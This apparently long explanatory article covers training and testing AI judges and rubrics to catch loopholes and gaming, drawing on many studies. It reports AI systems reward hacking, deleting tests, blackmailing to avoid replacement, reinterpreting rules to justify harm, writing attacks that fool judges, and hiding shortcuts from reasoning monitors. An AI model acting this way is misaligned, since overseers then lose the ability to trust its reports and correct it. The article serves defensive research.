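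On the researchers' own hate speech test, the model's F1 score was 91%, compared with 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. Its lowest score was 73%, on harassment. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared their model with other models but not with the same model trained without contradictory labels, so we can't tell how much the contradictions contributed. The test used posts and policy versions held out from training, but it covered the same seven areas.

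The method also trains the model to follow a policy's plain meaning, which would leave loopholes open. The researchers avoided criteria that depend on an author's intentions and used only policies that people could apply with F1 agreement of at least 0.9. If a restaurant's policy banned only dogs, a judge trained this way would presumably admit a monkey. Changing the purpose while keeping the wording fixed should teach a judge to read the purpose as closely as the wording, but this is untested.

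Their labelling shortcut is also unsuitable for loopholes. An AI system labelled each post under two wordings of the same policy, and people reviewed only the posts where the labels differed. Most loopholes remain when a rule is paraphrased, so the system would pass the price per second under both wordings and nobody would review it.

Relying on a model for all the labels is even riskier. *PROBE* (2026) trained an auditor to find policy violations by AI agents. An AI judge flagged 159 of 207 cases (77%), while people found violations in 20%. The judge missed four of those violations and wrongly flagged 121 other cases. The judge's verdicts were also part of the auditor's training reward. For one rule, on changing data without the user's confirmation, flagged violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed program check confirmed none of them.

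The training set also needs pairs in which the verdict should stay the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved and paraphrased public health information. A DeepSeek model judged this safe under the original policy and under one paraphrase of the policy, but unsafe under another paraphrase that mentioned an exception for authorised sharing earlier in the text. A developer can reword the rule about prices in several ways and keep every label unchanged, so that the judge learns which differences to ignore.

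There is better evidence on whether a judge can combine several verdicts into a decision. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* scored each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. If breaking any rule breaks the whole set, then

overall verdict = the highest verdict on any single rule

When judges gave a verdict on every rule and then an overall verdict in the same response, the verdicts nearly always fitted this equation. But the overall verdict often contradicted what the same judge decided when it saw each rule alone. The researchers trained Gemma 4 31B with a reward for making its overall verdict match those separate verdicts. On held-out scenarios, the contradiction rate fell from 71% to 38%. Training changed 36% of the overall verdicts but under 4% of the verdicts on individual rules.

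A judge that gives its wording and purpose verdicts together will therefore probably combine them correctly, but one verdict may influence the other. A developer can check for this by asking about the purpose in a separate request, and could use the same kind of training if the answers differ. The correct answers still have to come from human labels.

The judge's reasons need checking too. *AdaGuard* (2026) scores how well a judge's reasoning shows an understanding of the policy, with 40% of the score for stating the policy's scope, 30% for recognising exceptions and 30% for using its actual text. Reasoning gets full marks for the last part only if it would have been substantively different under another policy. None of the three parts covers the policy's purpose. A developer could add a fourth part that gives full marks only if the reasoning would have changed under a different purpose.

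### Judges built to check legal rules

Two projects trained models to check compliance with laws, but neither reports a test on loophole cases. *AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025) covers 25 kinds of misconduct under Singaporean regulations. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 scenarios with obvious violations, and four models caught 76% to 97% of them. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to hide the violations, producing 3,150 harder scenarios. Detection rates on these ranged from 3% to 52%.

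The rewritten scenarios disguise plain violations, such as a commuter sneaking a bite of a sandwich on a train where eating is banned. The method starts from conduct that a regulation forbids, so it gives a judge no practice with conduct that the regulation's words allow. One of the paper's examples comes closer to a technical breach. A passenger has to eat immediately for medical reasons, and the AI jury votes two to one that she broke the rule. But if the ban is meant to keep trains clean, the crumbs from her sandwich still work against that purpose, so an exception for her would rest on need.

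Nguyen and colleagues trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from 80% of the harder scenarios, and every trained model improved on the other 20%. They split the data by scenario rather than by rule, so the test probably covered the same kinds of misconduct as the training.

They also built juries from several models. For each new case, the system finds the most similar generated case, picks the models that judged it best, and shows them that case as an example. On the harder Singaporean scenarios, these juries of five caught 85% to 90% of violations, compared with 67% to 78% for randomly chosen juries of five. Each jury came from a pool of six models, so selection could exclude only one, and the example may explain much of the gain. These rates cover only violations, so a jury that flagged everything would score 100%.

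The juries did even better on real cases from newspapers, but many of those reports mentioned that officers had fined the person. Anyone who writes training cases should check for similar clues, because a judge can learn to look for the clue instead of applying the rule.

The other project concerns the modern slavery statements that Australian law requires from companies. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Rules*, built the Compliance Alignment Judge from an existing judge model, JudgeLRM-7B, and gave it rules written by experts. They didn't train this judge, but used its scores to train a smaller model, CALLM, which decides whether a sentence in a company's statement meets a legal criterion. CALLM's reward had four equal parts: two for format, one for the correct label and one for the judge's score.

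CALLM reached an average F1 score of 0.639 over nine criteria, compared with 0.559 for the same model trained without the judge's score. GPT-4o, given a few examples, scored 0.617. In a blind comparison, people preferred CALLM's explanations to GPT-4o's in 200 of 270 votes. These results are good evidence that feedback on how a model applies rules can improve its verdicts, and they support training a judge on reasons as well as labels.

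But the feedback favours a rule's wording, because the Compliance Alignment Judge rewards explanations that apply legal concepts exactly as defined and penalises those that use outside standards. Xu and colleagues found that CALLM became stricter about the rules and could reject a statement when a broken sentence was missing the words "approved by". The expert rules do include an example of vague language that shouldn't count as remedying a case of slavery. A test for loopholes could add many more sentences that sound like the required disclosure but give the reader no information.

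### Judges that learned from gamed outputs

Several projects have trained judges or reward models on outputs that exploit them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained judges that compare answers with a reference solution. About one in nine training examples was an opening sentence that contained no answer and was labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted very few empty answers, even of kinds absent from their training, and remained accurate on ordinary answers.

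*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a repeated version of this. The researchers searched for responses that earned undeservedly high scores, added about 1,000 of them to the training data, each as the worse response in a pair, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their search no longer found such responses, though a different kind of search might have.

Such training can help even if it makes a reward model score worse on ordinary measures. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the most heavily trained reward model had a higher error on ordinary validation data than the original. But an AI judge preferred the models trained with that reward model, and they had also drifted less from their starting point. A developer who chose the reward model with the lowest validation error would have rejected it.

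*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of gamed outputs, labels 173,561 attempts at programming problems, most of which came from prompts that encouraged shortcuts. It records separately whether the agent took a shortcut and whether the shortcut fooled the tests. An agent that deletes one test but fails another has still tried to cheat, and a detector trained only on successful cheating would learn to classify that attempt as honest. Training on attempted cheating instead improved detection substantially. This supports giving each case two labels, although *HACKTRACE*'s labels cover behaviour and success rather than a rule's wording and purpose.

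The researchers also tested their detector on 315 problems it hadn't seen in training. Given a shortcut and an honest attempt at the same problem, the detector scored the shortcut higher 99.7% of the time on average. When the researchers used detectors of this kind to penalise shortcuts in training, the share of passing solutions that used shortcuts fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The detector uses the agent's internal activations and simple features of the finished code, and never receives a policy.

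All four projects taught a model to recognise particular kinds of gaming, but none gave it a written policy with a stated purpose. No published judge appears to have been trained on loophole cases under such a policy.

### Whether explaining a rule helps

Even well-chosen contrast pairs leave some doubt about what the judge should learn. A judge trained on an example where a per-second price fails could learn that customers must understand the price, or only that prices must be monthly. Stating the reason for the rule might resolve the doubt. The evidence comes from three 2026 studies of models trained to act or answer users, so applying their results to judges is an inference.

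In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents discussing a specification like OpenAI's Model Spec, after general pretraining and before fine-tuning on examples. In one experiment, the explanation given in these documents changed how two models generalised from identical examples of preferences between cheeses. One model's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American political opinions.

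The researchers then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the last added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. They tested the models as company email agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. They also measured "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify harm:

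| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse resembles a judge's mistake in passing a loophole case, since both involve reading a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Because the texts compared were equal in length, the explanations can't have helped only by adding text. Subrules also helped, which fits the advice to combine a stated purpose with precise requirements such as page numbers.

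In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) changed the reasoning in the training examples. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which the assistant could have acted unethically to advance its goal but didn't. The rate of harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses with added instructions that made the assistant reason about its ethics and values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

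A dataset of about 3 million tokens worked even better. Users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude revised each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The rate was about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out that final revision. The equivalent for a judge would be to revise each explanation with the rule and its purpose in view before training on it. The scenarios that resembled the test also did less to prevent misbehaviour elsewhere, which is a good reason to hold out whole rules from the judge's training.

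Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards when its training encourages this.

In November 2026, Khursheed, Morris and Roger reported in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that giving a model reasons for its rules made little difference. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The three models did about equally well on tests of honesty and misalignment. When the researchers then rewarded them for answering harmful requests, the models learned to do so about equally often, and argued about equally often that the rule against harm didn't apply.

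This result is evidence against the idea that any reason attached to a rule will help. It is weaker evidence against stating a rule's purpose, because the reasons were of a different kind. The reason for avoiding harm in the constitution based on loyalty was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is a reason to obey the rule, but it doesn't help the model decide whether a particular request is harmful. A stated purpose such as "so that customers know what they will pay" does help a judge decide about a price per second. The study also used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so it could have missed a modest effect.

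Judges differ from the models in these studies in two ways that could make training on explanations less useful. An agent facing replacement may have a motive to reinterpret its rules, while a judge usually gains nothing by passing an output. If explanations work mainly by weakening that motive, they may do little for a judge. A judge can also read a rule's purpose alongside the rule each time it gives a verdict, so it may not need to learn the purpose in training. The studies didn't measure whether explanations lead a model to stretch a rule too far, which would make a judge flag acceptable outputs.

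A developer could use the 200 rules to test directly whether stating a rule's purpose helps a judge. Three judges would train on the same replies under the original purposes, with the same labels for the final decision. One would see only the rules, another the rules with added subrules, and the third the rules with their purposes. The subrules and purposes should be equally long, and for the 40 held-out rules, each judge should receive the same kind of policy it saw in training. If stating the purpose helps, the third judge will catch more loophole cases and also excuse more technical breaches. If it catches more loopholes but also flags more clean replies, it has mainly become more likely to flag any reply.

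## Testing the judge and repairing the rubric

After writing a policy and training a judge on contrast pairs, a developer still has to test how the judge handles loopholes. Overall accuracy can't show this, since the judge that read only the words was 96% accurate but caught no loopholes. The test needs enough loophole cases to give a reliable figure, and attacks that the policy's author didn't think of.

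### How many cases a test needs

If a judge catches 20 of 25 loophole cases, the best estimate of its detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be 65% or 90%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases caught, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Loophole cases caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
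|---|---|
| 20 of 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 of 250 | 75% to 84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

When a developer compares two judges on the same cases, only the cases where they disagree help show which is better. Suppose judge A catches 200 of 250 loopholes and judge B catches 188. If A alone caught 16 and B alone caught 4, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time. If A alone caught 40 and B alone caught 28, the totals would still differ by 12, but a split that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

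Ordinary traffic is a slow source of loopholes. If 2.5% of outputs are loophole cases, someone would have to label about 10,000 outputs to find 250, which takes 167 hours at a minute each. Developers therefore write most of their test cases, but a written set can't show how often the judge's flags will be right in use. That also depends on how common loopholes are:

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

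where b is the share of outputs that are loophole cases, r is the share of those that the judge catches, and f is the share of other outputs that it wrongly flags. Consider a judge that looks only for loopholes. If b is 2.5%, r is 80% and f is 5%, then in every 1,000 outputs it raises 20 correct flags and about 49 wrong ones, so it is right in only 29% of its flags.

Catching every loophole would raise that figure only to 34%, while cutting false flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to 67%. A test of loophole detection therefore also needs several hundred acceptable outputs, including technical breaches. Given 250 acceptable outputs, a judge that wrongly flags 1% will typically flag two or three. That sample is large enough to distinguish it from a judge that flags 5%, but not from one that flags 2%.

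### Judges that overlook requirements or add their own

Before testing whether a judge can recognize a rule's purpose, a developer should check that it can apply the rule's wording. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each pairing a long output with one written criterion. The outputs were research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

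The score was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the research reports with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records with 89.4%. People's own labels, scored against the final labels, averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records. The best models were about as accurate as the people, although the people's labels had helped to determine the final ones.

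Peng and colleagues examined the leading models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In some, the judge accepted partial evidence as satisfying the whole criterion. In others, it added a requirement the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording or an explanation nobody had asked for.

In one of their examples, condensed from a real case, a judge went wrong by thinking about the wrong purpose. A user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent refused, but in its refusal it revealed the hidden instruction to keep such keys secret. The criterion required the agent to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge decided the agent had met it, because the agent had refused to reveal secrets. The judge missed a plain violation because it substituted a general idea of safe behaviour for the written requirement. A developer who tells a judge to follow a rule's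 purpose should look for this mistake in particular.

Models differed in strictness, and the same model could be strict in one setting and lenient in another. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient, while Claude stayed strict about facts and formatting. The three models mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. When two of them disagree, that is therefore a useful reason to send the case to a person.

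Asking one model repeatedly is less useful. Majority voting improved accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. Peng and colleagues point out that more votes can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. For example, a judge that always reads "no dogs" literally will admit the monkey however many votes are taken.

Asking a judge about several criteria at once saved money but reduced accuracy. On the coding records, all six models tested this way scored lower with four or five criteria per request, often by ten points or more. An instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a prompt that helps one judge may not help another. These comparisons used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding cases, so smaller differences could be chance.

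None of these scores measures loophole detection. The researchers removed criteria that called for subjective judgment, and the correct label depended on whether the output met the written requirement, so a judge could score 100% and still pass every output that exploits a loophole. This kind of test is suited to checking the judge's verdict on the wording, but checking its verdict on the purpose requires separate cases and a separate score.

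### Verdicts that follow from the rubric alone

A judge's verdict should depend on the output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, grade answers against physicians' criteria from HealthBench. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its scores were above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, even after the researchers allowed for the unequal numbers of passes and failures. A test on criteria for research questions gave a similar result.

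Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every medical answer satisfies a criterion against recommending a dangerous dose, but few satisfy one that requires a specific drug and its starting dose. Predictable verdicts therefore don't prove that the judge ignores the answers.

The researchers recognised this and tested the judge more directly in two ways. In one test, another model wrote two answers to the same medical question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the expected direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

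Some of the opposites may not have been true opposites, because a small model wrote them and the researchers describe only a qualitative check. The judge was also far weaker than current ones. The result therefore supports testing judges this way more than it supports any general conclusion about judges. A developer can use both parts of the method. A classifier that sees only the policy gives a baseline, and a judge that barely beats it makes little use of the outputs. Reversing the output is the same idea as scoring a judge on contrast pairs.

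### Rewording the policy

A judge's verdict should also stay the same when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and change when the meaning changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested both requirements on records of AI agents' conduct. The rewrites meant to preserve the meaning changed the sentence structure, swapped words for synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites kept all six aspects of meaning the researchers had listed, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and who has to prove what.

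Some judges change their verdicts when nothing has changed at all, so the researchers subtracted that variation:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same request is repeated

They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts from unsafe to safe.

| Judge | Changes when repeated | Excess from equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient |
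|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the equivalent rewrites, moving the exceptions produced the largest excess in three of the four low-cost judges (all but GPT-5.6 Sol are low-cost), at 9.1% for DeepSeek, 6.4% for Claude Haiku and 2.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Of the more than 500 changes from strict to lenient, all but one went in the right direction.

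The judges reacted much more strongly to real changes in the policy than to cosmetic ones. Changing the standard altered 32% to 71% of verdicts, while equivalent rewrites altered at most 7.6% on average beyond the normal variation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to both "with comparable strength". The judges clearly read the policy, but its layout also caused some mistakes, and an error rate of even a few per cent matters when only a few per cent of outputs exploit a loophole.

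The paper combines its results into a Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess changes + 0.3 × share of changes in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of changes on clear cases)

with a minimum of 0. The last term counts how many of a judge's changed verdicts came from an equivalent rewrite of a case that wasn't ambiguous. It dominates the score. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 1 − 5 × (0.3 × 0.31) = 0.54, which the paper labels "Fragile", although equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repetition did.

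The term is misleading because it does not reflect how many verdicts changed. In the main sample, half the cases were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. If changes were spread evenly across cases and kinds of rewrite, 30% of them (0.5 × 0.6) would count against the judge, almost exactly GPT-5.6 Sol's figure. A judge that changed only two verdicts, both on clear cases, would score 0. Developers should look at the separate measurements instead.

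They should also measure them on their own policy. When the researchers repeated the test with a different policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the smallest excess among the four low-cost judges to the largest. Even adding version numbers and notes about review committees changed up to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

### Attacking a criterion on purpose

The tests so far use outputs that nobody designed to exploit the rubric. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured how easily a model can exploit one on purpose. The researchers, who work at Amazon, studied rubrics meant for use across many requests. Three models take part in the test:

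1. The attacker, Kimi K2 Thinking, sees a request, a good answer and one criterion. It has to write a response that will score at least 7 out of 10 but violates the criterion's intent. Each attempt uses one of six tactics, such as inventing statistics, hiding thin content behind headings and tables, or mixing true statements with subtle errors.
2. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores the response on that criterion.
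3. The verifier, Mistral Large 3, examines each response that scored 7 or more and decides whether it earned the score or gamed the criterion.

The verified fool rate is the share of all attempts that succeed:

fool rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ [score of response i ≥ 7] × Vᵢ

The bracket equals 1 if the response scored high enough and 0 if it didn't, and Vᵢ is 1 if the verifier found an exploit. Roy and colleagues used 500 attempts per criterion. If 300 of them scored 7 or more and the verifier found exploits in 232 of those, the fool rate would be 232/500, or 46.4%. This was the actual average for the rubrics they built from people's preferences between pairs of responses.

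### Why agreement doesn't prevent fooling

Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five other methods. They measured agreement between three judges with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The averages over four datasets show no simple relation between agreement and the fool rate:

| Source of the rubric | Agreement (alpha) | Fool rate |
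|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

On one dataset, judges using Inverse CAI's rubric agreed with an alpha of 0.81, but the attacker fooled the judge in 69% of attempts. The rubric's three criteria favoured a confident and direct tone, a focus on empathy, and avoiding abrupt punctuation. Such features are easy for judges to agree on and for an attacker to include in a useless response.

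High agreement may therefore mean only that the judges share a mistake, as when they all admit the monkey. Roy and colleagues also measured agreement on ordinary responses, so their measurement couldn't have shown how the judges would react to attacks.

The comparison also suggests that precise criteria can make an attacker's job easier. AgentEval uses four broad qualities: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. PReMISE's criteria are more specific. One requires claims to come from reported evidence or established mechanisms, so an attacker knows to write text that looks like a citation or uses the vocabulary of a mechanism, without any real evidence or mechanism to support it. The restaurant owner has the same problem, because a ban that names dogs also shows people which animals it doesn't cover.

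This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Inverse CAI's criteria are also short and general, yet attackers fooled the judge more often when it used them than when it used PReMISE's. A vague criterion may also have a low fool rate because the verifier can't tell what would violate it, so bad responses pass without counting as exploits. Another likely cause of Auto-Rubric's low rate is that its criteria rarely applied. On the one dataset where the researchers checked, the criteria applied to only 3% of requests, since many of the criteria were about a single task, such as converting pounds to ounces.

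### How far to trust the verifier

The main text of PReMISE describes the verifier as blind to the judge's score, but the verifier's published prompt states that an AI judge gave the response at least 7 out of 10. The appendix also calls the verifier blind to the criterion, although the prompt includes the criterion.

The prompt then lists warning signs and tells the verifier to report an exploit if it sees any of them. The signs include invented citations, elaborate formatting around thin content, and formal language in reply to a casual question. Several match the attacker's tactics, so the verifier is well prepared for those attacks but less prepared for others. For example, a phone company's reply that gives a plan's price per second shows none of the listed signs, even though it defeats the purpose of the rule on prices.

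Three people checked the verifier on 42 high-scoring responses, 25 from the attacker and 17 ordinary ones. The verifier reported 22 exploits, and at least two of the three people agreed with 16 of them, a precision of 72.7%. With only 22 cases, the 95% interval runs from 52% to 87%. The verifier missed 3 of the 19 exploits that people found.

The verifier's precision on attacks alone may be higher, because all 19 real exploits were among the attacker's responses, while some of the six false alarms may have been ordinary responses, which don't enter the fool rate. Any false alarms that do enter it inflate it, so it isn't certain to be a lower bound on how exploitable a rubric is. Roy and colleagues call it one because a stronger attacker might do better. The rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a criterion under the same attack than as an absolute figure.

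A developer who repeats the test should give the verifier the rule's stated purpose, withhold the judge's verdict, and mix in ordinary responses without labeling them. People should check a few hundred of the verifier's decisions.

### Repairing a criterion

To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues collect the judge's correct and mistaken decisions on it, along with borderline cases and ones where judges disagreed. A model then proposes new wording, using only seven kinds of edit:

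| Edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Applicability gate | States which requests the criterion covers |
| Do-not-reward clause | Names features that earn no credit, such as headings that add no content |
| Maximum-score cap | Limits the score of a response with a serious fault |
| Decomposition | Splits a criterion that covers several qualities |
| Abstract-to-observable rewrite | Replaces a vague quality with things a judge can look for |
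| False-positive anchor | Describes a known trick and states that it doesn't meet the criterion |
| Non-compensation rule | Stops good marks on minor points from making up for failure on the main one |

One criterion originally rewarded strong reasoning and logical thinking, with higher scores for deeper analysis. An attacker could satisfy it with a long response full of words such as "therefore". The repaired version requires the response to identify its assumptions, show the intermediate steps and reach conclusions that follow from its premises. If a step contradicts a premise or the conclusion doesn't follow, the response scores at most 2 out of 5. The repair replaces abstract qualities with observable ones and caps the score, so a judge that applies the criterion correctly can no longer give a high score to a well-presented but invalid argument.

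A criterion may not exceed 150 words or contain more than two clauses against gaming, which stops repairs from piling up. The system tests each proposal on separate cases and accepts it only if

fool rate (new) < fool rate (old), and reliability (new) ≥ reliability (old) − δ

where δ is the loss of reliability that the developer will tolerate. Roy and colleagues tried a setting that allowed no loss on the development cases and one that allowed any loss:

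| Version of the rubric | Fool rate | Agreement (alpha) | Verdicts that varied across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 26.3% |
| Repaired, no loss of reliability allowed | 36.0% | 0.519 | 27.4% |
| Repaired, any loss allowed | 29.9% | 0.488 | 31.3% |

The repairs cut successful attacks by about a fifth with little loss of agreement, or by about a third with a larger loss. The repaired criteria are still specific, so precision alone doesn't make a rubric easy to exploit. Describing the feature that matters precisely and warning about its usual imitations seems to help.

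But the attacker still succeeded in at least three attempts out of ten. The fool rate also doesn't count good responses that the judge wrongly fails, so a judge that never gave more than 6 out of 10 would have a fool rate of zero. Caps and do-not-reward clauses can lower the scores of good responses too. The procedure checks whether judges still agree and still prefer the responses people prefer, but not how many good responses the new wording would fail. With every fool rate, a developer should therefore also report the share of good responses that still pass. If the policy is meant to excuse technical breaches, those good responses should include some.

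The rewritten rule on citations in research summaries still allowed a summary made of vague claims, such as "Sales have changed in various ways over the years". To repair it, the author could add that a claim counts only if the cited page could have shown it to be false. Few pages could contradict the sentence about sales, so the summary would now fail. An attacker might respond with precise but trivial claims, such as each document's date and number of pages. Blocking those would require the separate rule on what a summary must include, and the rubric would then need another round of attacks.

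### Repeated attack and repair

Yang and colleagues automated such rounds in RubricArmor, which writes a separate rubric for every request and attacks it up to seven times. It stops early after three rounds without a successful repair. It also records past attacks and accepted changes so that a new repair is less likely to undo an old one.

An attack succeeds only if the response meets every criterion and a separate quality judge confirms that the response has a serious defect. A repair succeeds only if the same response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the repair kept the valid criteria. Each criterion must test one thing, include the facts the judge needs and not overlap with the others. The repair for the question about France adds a check on the additional fact, and the repair for the question about convergence specifies what a correct definition must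 contain.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired responses, with one response in each pair better than the other. Rubrics written directly from the request gave the better response the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor writes out full responses that try to exploit the rubric. Its accuracy was 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric, and 71.7% when it looked for exploits without writing out full responses. In training, models rewarded with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

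PReMISE's repairs against gaming, by contrast, left its judges' accuracy on such pairs almost unchanged, at about 65%. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when Roy and colleagues instead kept only the criteria that usually favoured the response people preferred. RubricArmor may have gained more because a rubric for one question can contain the correct answer, while a policy that covers thousands of requests has to describe good answers in general. Loopholes in a company's policy resemble the problem PReMISE tackled, so its smaller gains are probably the better guide to how much repairs would help there.

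Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure how often a new attacker could beat the repaired rubric. RubricArmor relies on its quality judge's own standard for what counts as a serious defect. If that judge marks down short answers, the repairs will add requirements that the policy's author never wanted. For example, a repair to the France rubric that required the right continent would fail the correct answer "Paris". Penalising false statements about the continent would avoid this. The policy's owner should read the accepted changes, and the developer should rerun the complete set of loophole cases, technical breaches and clean outputs after each one.

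### When the judge supplies the reward

A model in training may make millions of attempts, compared with the 500 an attacker makes in a test, and every success makes the model more likely to try the same thing again. If a model finds a loophole once in 10,000 responses, a test with 500 attempts will probably miss it, but a million training responses will include about a hundred rewarded examples.

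A standard result about reward training shows how quickly a rare response can spread. Training often rewards high scores and also penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With unlimited training, the probabilities settle at

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that honest responses earn 0.7, a loophole earns 1, and the loophole begins at 0.1% of responses. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the loophole's odds by e^(0.3/0.05), or about 400, and it ends up at 29% of responses. Real training doesn't reach this limit exactly, but the calculation shows why the size of the undeserved reward matters as much as how often the loophole turns up in a test. A repair that lowers the loophole's score from 1 to 0.8 would leave it at under 1%.

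Training can also teach a model to hide a loophole from the people looking for it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

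If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the problem by searching the reasoning for hacking terms would have concluded that it was shrinking.

The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Google described one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The direction of the change is to be expected, though, because the model could avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

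A judge that supplies reward should therefore score the output without penalising what the model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still let a separate monitor read the reasoning, provided its findings don't affect the reward. They also need a check on the outputs that isn't used in training, such as people testing random claims in summaries that the judge passed. If 5% of high-scoring outputs exploit a loophole, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the sample has to be 299 for the same chance. Once the results of that check feed into the reward, the model can learn to beat it too, and developers need a new one.
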